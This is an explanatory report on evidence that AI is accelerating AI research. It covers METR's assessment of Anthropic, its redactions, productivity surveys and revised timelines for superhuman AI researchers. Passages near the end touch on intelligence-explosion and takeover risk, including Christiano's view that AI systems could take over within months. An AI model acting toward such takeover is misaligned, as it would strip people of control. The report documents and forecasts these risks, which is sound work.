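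The figure had risen to 5.7 by October, and the typical researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Other measures of activity grew more slowly or not at all. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) points out that OpenAI's November charts show roughly eight times as much code per contributor, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. A shortage of chips for experiments would produce this pattern. Researchers may also have been running fewer but better experiments.

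More output also requires more checking. OpenAI released a set of mathematical manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them within a day, after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. It revised fourteen others the same day. A proof checker can catch such mistakes in mathematics, but a flawed experiment may go unnoticed for months.

### Do researchers know how much AI helps them?

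Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of the self-improvement loop on a gain of this size. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already judged a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be weak evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

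METR's doubts come partly from its own experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of about five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

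The programmers therefore overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by as much, their fourfold gain was really about 2.7-fold. But there is no particular reason to expect the same error, because the tools had improved greatly and people may judge large effects better than small ones.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both margins of error included no effect. The bigger problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the work where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gains were larger.

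OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40%. If six people with agents do the work of ten without, each gets about 1.7 times as much done. These are still only opinions, and from another company, but weighing agents against colleagues may make people think harder about their answer.

A fourfold gain for researchers would not make research four times as fast, because they also need computing power. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Informal estimates by Anthropic staff have kept rising, and Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that by November they thought AI was multiplying their work about 12-fold.

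### Company work against benchmarks

Naam argued in November that benchmarks are badly misleading about AI's ability to do real research. He converted ECI scores into time horizons and estimated that the best model available on 1 September could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times the horizon he found for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also gives ratios of 33 and 41, which are smaller because they compare each company's horizon with the benchmark horizon of its own model.

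The 12 minutes for OpenAI is close to the 16 minutes implied by the success rates in its November report. At 50% success, the gap between METR's tasks and real work is narrower. GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, roughly 18 times the 2.2 hours implied for real work.

Naam records three replies from critics:

- **The ECI may be the wrong measure.** The benchmark horizons in his comparison are conversions from an index, and the conversion could be off. But one ECI point lengthens the horizon by about 17%, so the index would have to overrate these models by some 22 points to explain a 33-fold gap. That is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.
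- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic and criticises the company for not publishing any. Its models could be much better at real work, but GPT-6.2 Astra is close to Anthropic's best model on the ECI, so a lead large enough to close the gap would be surprising.
- **Some tasks may be impossible.** People sometimes ask agents for things that nobody could do with the information given, which benchmark designers try to avoid. On a curve as steep as GPT-5's, if 15% of tasks were impossible, the measured 80% horizon would be about a sixth of the horizon on the remaining tasks. With 18%, it would be about an eighteenth, and with 20%, no model could reach 80% at any length.

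Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the difference in level, but not why the 80% horizon grew so slowly, because a constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor. Naam's evidence is strongest for work that has to be right nearly every time. A researcher who can check results and discard failures benefits more from a model that succeeds half the time, and the length of task that models complete half the time has grown much faster.

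### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, Arvind Narayanan described the path from delegating tasks to an intelligence explosion as a chain of steps. Such a chain needs at least four links:

1. AI completes tasks that researchers hand over to it.
2. Those researchers then get more done overall, even after checking and correcting the AI's work.
3. The additional work makes AI itself improve faster.
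4. The improved AI speeds up research again, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The companies' figures are good evidence for the first link where tasks are well defined. The second link didn't hold in METR's first trial, although it probably holds for most AI researchers now. Counting code or agent-hours can't establish the third link. That requires measuring the models the research produces, as METR tried to do in its November assessment of Anthropic. The fourth link is the condition that r × φ is above 1, and a company could automate much of its research without meeting it.

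## Has AI's help made AI progress faster?

AI's help has probably made progress faster at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that most of the speed-up came from AI. Outsiders can partly check the size of the speed-up against public benchmark scores, but they mostly have to trust METR's guess about its cause, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

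### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the time of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list, which also includes figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and relied on scores from Anthropic for those models.

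The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers models that Anthropic has not released. METR compared how fast scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Comparison | Growth since October 2025, relative to earlier growth |
|---|---|
| Main AECI estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
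| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier rate, making in one year the progress that would previously have taken nearly two. The 95% interval accounts for chance variation in the scores but not for uncertainty about METR's main method. Under the least favourable alternative method, the ratio is 1.1, which would barely be an acceleration. The estimate is also sensitive to a few recent models. Mowshowitz reports that adding the newest internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9.

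METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could exaggerate its speed-up. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which could distort the comparison between them. Only the first explanation would weaken METR's main finding.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. METR calls its 80% estimate substantially uncertain, but it is more confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

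The guess applies to October 2026, not to the whole year. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, also takes the report to mean that several causes may have started the acceleration, but AI is now the main thing sustaining it.

According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led under 1% of research in February and 26% in August. If AI's help were the main cause of faster progress, the pace should have kept rising through 2026. If the pace instead doubled in October 2025 and then held steady, AI's contribution must have grown about as fast as some other contribution shrank, which is possible but would be a coincidence.

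dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, suggests a different history, in which progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. This would fit the growth in Claude's role better. The evidence can't settle it, because the margins of error are wide and there are few models to compare.

Hiring is another possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them considered it the most important factor. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year, though new recruits take time to become experts. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

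### A delayed speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR with a rival explanation. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company began training them to reason with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar change until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the industry as a whole did not speed up fourfold. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, since coding agents were still poor in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic's speed-up came from the same kind of training a year later.

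This would explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, some of which had already sped up, and why the pace began to change before Claude was leading much of the research.

The sizes of the two speed-ups fit that explanation less well. According to dprkay, AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The leading scores on Epoch AI's public index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and 15 afterwards. If a point means roughly the same on both scales, Anthropic was already improving as fast before its speed-up as the industry did after reasoning models arrived. In that case, catching up with OpenAI's training methods would not explain a rate of 29 points a year. But the two scales may differ, so this is only a partial answer.

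The two explanations predict different things for 2027. A new training method should speed up progress once, after which the rate should hold steady, or even fall once the easy gains are used up. Help from AI should keep speeding up progress as the models get better.

### One big jump

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, did much better than earlier Claude models, and fitting a line through the scores can make one large jump look like a faster trend. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that the apparent speedup is just one jump, because their scores kept climbing quickly afterwards.

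dprkay tested a mixture of the two by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, the figure is 1.69. So even after allowing for a jump, some acceleration remains, though less than METR's central estimate. These are quick refits of a few points read from a published chart, and they carry less weight than METR's analysis.

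Taken alone, recent models in the smaller Opus line improve by 34.8 points a year on dprkay's trend, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos models. Opus can't keep gaining on Mythos at that rate for long without overtaking it. One likely reason for the faster gains is distillation, since Anthropic can now train Opus on the output of a stronger model. That would really improve Opus, but it would speed up its progress only temporarily.

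### Tests with clear answers

METR's estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually a correct answer, and METR calls the link to wider real-world abilities uncertain. Similarly, most of the evidence in Epoch AI's study of the speed-up in 2024 came from programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

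Companies also choose what to train for. If Anthropic put more effort from late 2025 into the subjects its index covers, scores would have risen faster without an equal gain elsewhere. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others, which is some reassurance, but this is one of two explanations for the same gap, and METR doesn't say which is right.

Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearly saturated, so a model's position on the scale depends on a few remaining questions, some of which may be faulty. dprkay suggests that the index may also tend to produce straight lines, because people write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do. This makes it hard to tell whether a change in the line reflects the models or the tests.

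### Did METR find any bottlenecks?

METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Lorica says the finding covers the next year. The finding is useful because METR looked at internal data on several stages of training, while most arguments about bottlenecks rely on theory or a few public numbers. But Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't tell whether METR ruled out a shortage of computing power for experiments or merely saw no sign of one yet.

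People are still a bottleneck because AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them. Researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", meaning early hints that AI might soon be able to. If people keep doing the hardest part of the work, that part will eventually limit the pace of progress, as in Amdahl's law.

The finding also doesn't establish that acceleration will continue on its own. AI's help is enough to move progress from one steady rate to a faster one, but progress will keep speeding up only if r × φ stays above 1, and METR published no measurement of that.

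### What the public can't check

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, and details of forecasts and bottlenecks. Anthropic said it redacted this material to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. It was allowed to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR was allowed to disclose that it had done so.

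Brinsa (2026) complains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got the verdict without the evidence. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting a report at all, and he backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Full publication might not end the argument, though, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

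The report came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. The Associated Press reported that the offering could be the biggest ever (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Evidence of fast progress might attract investors and evidence of danger might deter them, so Anthropic had a financial interest in the report's contents. That conflict of interest doesn't show that the sale influenced METR's conclusions.

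METR takes donations and does not accept payment from the companies it assesses, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data for the assessment. METR also says that AI companies provide access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for tests. The tokens probably matter little to its finances, since METR's *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million from funders in the six months to August.

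Access matters more, because METR can't do this work without a company's cooperation. It warns that criticising redactions could make companies less willing to give it access again. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

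METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic before, which makes it less likely that METR would endorse a conclusion just because the company wanted it to. In May, METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

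### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR saw, gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but made the company sound more certain than it was.

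The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

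METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a warning threshold should come well before the danger.

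With so much uncertainty, nobody can say exactly when progress passed twice the old rate. The answer also depends on which earlier period is used as the baseline. METR says one reason its estimate could be too high is that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest earlier period.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much faster.

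Her first step is from overall progress to algorithms. She measures progress by effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all the extra growth. Suppose training compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency tenfold, so effective compute grew 50-fold. Doubling the pace means growing 50 × 50 = 2,500-fold in a year. With training compute still growing fivefold, efficiency has to grow 500-fold, which is 2.7 times as many doublings as before. In general, algorithms have to improve

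x = 1 + (m − 1)/a

times as fast, where m is the overall speed-up and a is the share of earlier growth, counted in doublings, that came from algorithms. With m = 2, x is 3 if algorithms provided half of the earlier growth and 2.5 if they provided two-thirds. Cotra gives 2.5 to 3 as reasonable and then uses 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

The second step is to estimate how much faster researchers must work to speed up algorithmic progress. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labour and computing power for experiments count about equally. Because the extra speed has to come from labour, multiplying research effort by x takes x² times the labour. A 2- to 3-fold increase in research effort therefore requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

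The first row of the table assumes that the pace doubled entirely because of AI and that algorithms provided two-thirds of earlier growth. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Algorithms improve | Researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times as fast |
| AI explains 80% of the extra speed | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
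| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 4 times | 16 times |
| Algorithms provided half of earlier growth | 3 times | 9 times |
| Labour has two-thirds of the weight in research | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Labour has one-third of the weight | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| Labour is a poor substitute for chips (σ = 0.5) | 2.5 times | No speed is enough |

METR considers both 1.4 and 3 possible, but moving from one to the other changes the answer sixfold. The last row also shows that if METR is right about the speed-up and AI's share of it, chips can't yet be as strict a bottleneck as some models of AI research assume.

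Cotra's third step accounts for easy ideas running out. When algorithms improve faster, researchers use up the easy improvements faster, and each new one takes more work. AI's help must therefore keep growing to maintain the new rate of progress. Cotra suggests that after several months of this, the necessary speed-up would be about tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

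Even 10 may be too low on her own assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research staff and computing power had each roughly tripled every year. If that growth was needed to sustain the old pace, progress x times as fast requires research effort to multiply by 3^x each year. At twice the old pace, six months of faster progress raises the necessary labour from 4 times to 12 times. At 2.5 times the old pace, it rises from 6.3 times to about 32 times, far more than anybody at Anthropic reports.

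Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help more than giving each researcher nine assistants, who would duplicate work and need instructions. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition, and in April it called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely.

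Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. This agreement is weak support for her figure, since her range is wide and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. When METR (2026) surveyed people about AI's effect on their work, the median answers were a 3-fold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR thinks even those figures may be too high.

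Other evidence gives a lower limit. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated the gain from coding agents alone, starting from the eightfold rise in code merged by Anthropic's engineers. Assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, he found that the gain was more than twofold in every model he tried (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

These figures provide a check on METR's guess. Before allowing for easy ideas running out, a fourfold gain in labour would double the pace of algorithmic progress and make overall progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. A twofold gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. If AI is responsible for most of a doubling, researchers must be getting more help than Kwa's minimum, and probably more than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in March.

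## What do forecasters expect, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project used it to revise its forecasts. This small research group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially, although the group thinks people urgently should.

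### From a speed-up to a date

The group's simplest methods extend a trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described one in August that needs only three numbers. It forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The time left is

months = T × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

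U₀ is today's uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and U₁ is the uplift at the milestone. Subtracting 1 from each leaves only the speed that AI adds, and T is the number of months that added speed takes to double. Kokotajlo chose 2 for U₀, 20 for U₁ and five months for T, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. If U₀ were 4, the gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the date would be about September 2027. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the date would be April 2030. Nobody knows today's uplift well enough to get a precise date from this method.

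The November update puts several such extrapolations beside a model with feedback:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model with feedback, matched to METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up of research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
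| Simple feedback model by Tom Davidson, assuming an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

In the full model, the group gives each uncertain quantity a range of values, then simulates many possible futures by drawing from those ranges. For the November update, the group kept only the simulations in which AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its usual pace by that month. That figure comes from METR's estimates that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the change.

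The group also tried keeping only simulations that matched a second estimate, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which made the forecast date later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast, but most of the simulations that matched only the November figure had grown even faster.

### One report, several methods

The methods that give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 are less independent than they appear. Most use data from or about Anthropic, and the feedback model's date depends directly on METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report influenced them more than any other evidence. If AI explained only 30% of the doubling, AI's speed-up would be about 1.2 instead of 1.7, and the group would have kept a very different set of simulations.

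In August, the group's model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. Either the model or the measurement could have been wrong. Suppose METR's method would wrongly indicate such a speed-up one time in ten. Someone who still trusted the August model would then put the chance that the speed-up was real at no more than 29%. The group trusted METR and concluded that its own model had predicted progress that was too slow. That may well be right, but the group hasn't established what was wrong with the model, and the February date comes from simulations the group had considered very unlikely three months earlier.

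### The group's changing dates

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors called this faster than their median expectation. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and to 70–90% in August.

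The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main reasons were longer time horizons in METR's tests and a shorter doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

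The August update changed little. Kokotajlo still gave SAR only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later, he and all his co-authors expected it in 2027.

The latest dates are therefore closer to the original scenario than to the group's forecasts from a year ago. That doesn't show the scenario was right, since the events it describes for 2027 haven't happened yet. In August, AI's contribution to software research was far behind the scenario, further behind than most other measures, but by November the group put AI's speed-up of overall progress five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's help grew enormously in three months, or at least one of the estimates was badly wrong.

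### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

Most other forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

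Todd himself underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

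Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) surveyed 339 experts, and their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

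Todd has some stake in this conclusion because he had argued for short timelines, though he is open about the forecasts he got wrong. A more important limitation is that benchmarks, mathematics and revenue are easy to score and are also where AI has done best. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasts of fast progress have also been wrong. ryan_greenblatt thought models might reach eight-hour time horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached only two or three hours. Redwood Research's later post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports an error in the other direction. Its author had expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code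 within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing just over 80% of the code at Amodei's own company. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that when an AI company's leader says six months, we should expect six to eighteen.

Older predictions of general machine intelligence fared much worse. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The ultraintelligent machine that Good predicted didn't arrive in the twentieth century either. In 1990, Kurzweil predicted from the improvement of chess programs that a computer would beat the best human players by 2000, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Kurzweil could extend decades of steady gains on a rating scale, whereas Simon had no measured trend to extend. Today's forecasters have trends, but SAR lies beyond anything they have measured.

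### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers gave much later dates in the last large surveys, but their answers depended heavily on the question. In 2023, the combined forecast in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap makes little sense. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that the two 50% dates had moved by 13 and 48 years, respectively, in one year.

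The survey has asked about an intelligence explosion since its first round in 2016. In every round up to 2023, most respondents gave the feedback argument for one at least about an even chance of being broadly right. Many researchers thus found the argument credible but expected machines that could start an explosion to be decades away.

The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers to a further round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The researchers responded in 2024, before AI did much AI research, so even this survey is weak evidence of what researchers believe now. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents to a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Their support for a slowdown is relevant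 to whether the AI Futures Project's assumption of no slowdown will hold, though it isn't a forecast.

### After the METR report

In November, several other forecasters brought their dates forward, including the group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*).

The revision by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is more striking because he had long argued that AI's impact would build up gradually. In 2022, he gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it then did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Mowshowitz is less confident about 2027, putting the chance of SAR that year somewhat below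 50%, though he would be surprised to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. He also asks why people needed a METR report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress.

Slower forecasts often concern a different event. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations must turn new methods into products, learn to use them and rearrange their work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors for similar reasons. In a joint article later that year, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would probably soon score near the maximum on most existing benchmarks, and that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon such AI will exist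 and whether automating AI research would produce it.

### Why the dates differ

The AI Futures Project sees SAR as the main hurdle and expects AI that beats experts at everything else to follow within months. Tadepalli, who had earlier largely endorsed METR's findings, points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only AI research, so they are no evidence that going from SAR to this broader AI will be easy. People who expect slower progress usually argue that superhuman AI researchers would still lack data from other fields, such as medicine or law. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't take a side. The point weakens the case for the 35–65% forecast but not the forecast for SAR.

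Tadepalli's other objection does threaten the forecast for SAR. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of Anthropic's speed-up, but he thinks extra computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, AI contributed less to the speed-up than METR guessed, and the pace of progress will depend more on the supply of chips.

Forecasters also disagree about whether progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates this from when full automation will arrive. He sees the report as strong evidence that full automation is near and moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Someone could expect full automation soon and still expect steady progress afterwards.

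### What 2027 could settle

Whether SAR arrives in 2027 is a weaker test than it seems. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 60% chance and another gives it 10%. If it arrives, the evidence favours the first by six to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 2.25 to one, because the first had allowed a 40% chance of that anyway. Other observations during the year may therefore tell us more:

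| Observation | Favours faster forecasts if | Favours slower forecasts if |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability scores | Their growth keeps speeding up | Growth stays at about twice the old pace, or slows |
| Computing power for experiments | Progress holds up where this grows more slowly | Progress slows along with it |
| Tasks AI completes 80% of the time inside companies | They lengthen from minutes to many hours | They stay short while benchmark scores rise |
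| Work outside AI research | Models soon meet employers' standards there too | Models keep failing despite big gains in AI research |

In the third row, which has the clearest starting point, Naam calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario implied 80% time horizons more than 110 times as long as those found inside OpenAI and Google. For OpenAI, the scenario implied about 22 hours, compared with the 12 minutes found.

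Anthropic gave an earlier date, predicting that "powerful AI", meaning systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction specific enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true.

A deliberate slowdown would make these forecasts harder to judge. The AI Futures Project made its forecast only for a world without such a slowdown, so if companies or governments slowed AI development in 2027 and SAR failed to appear, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.
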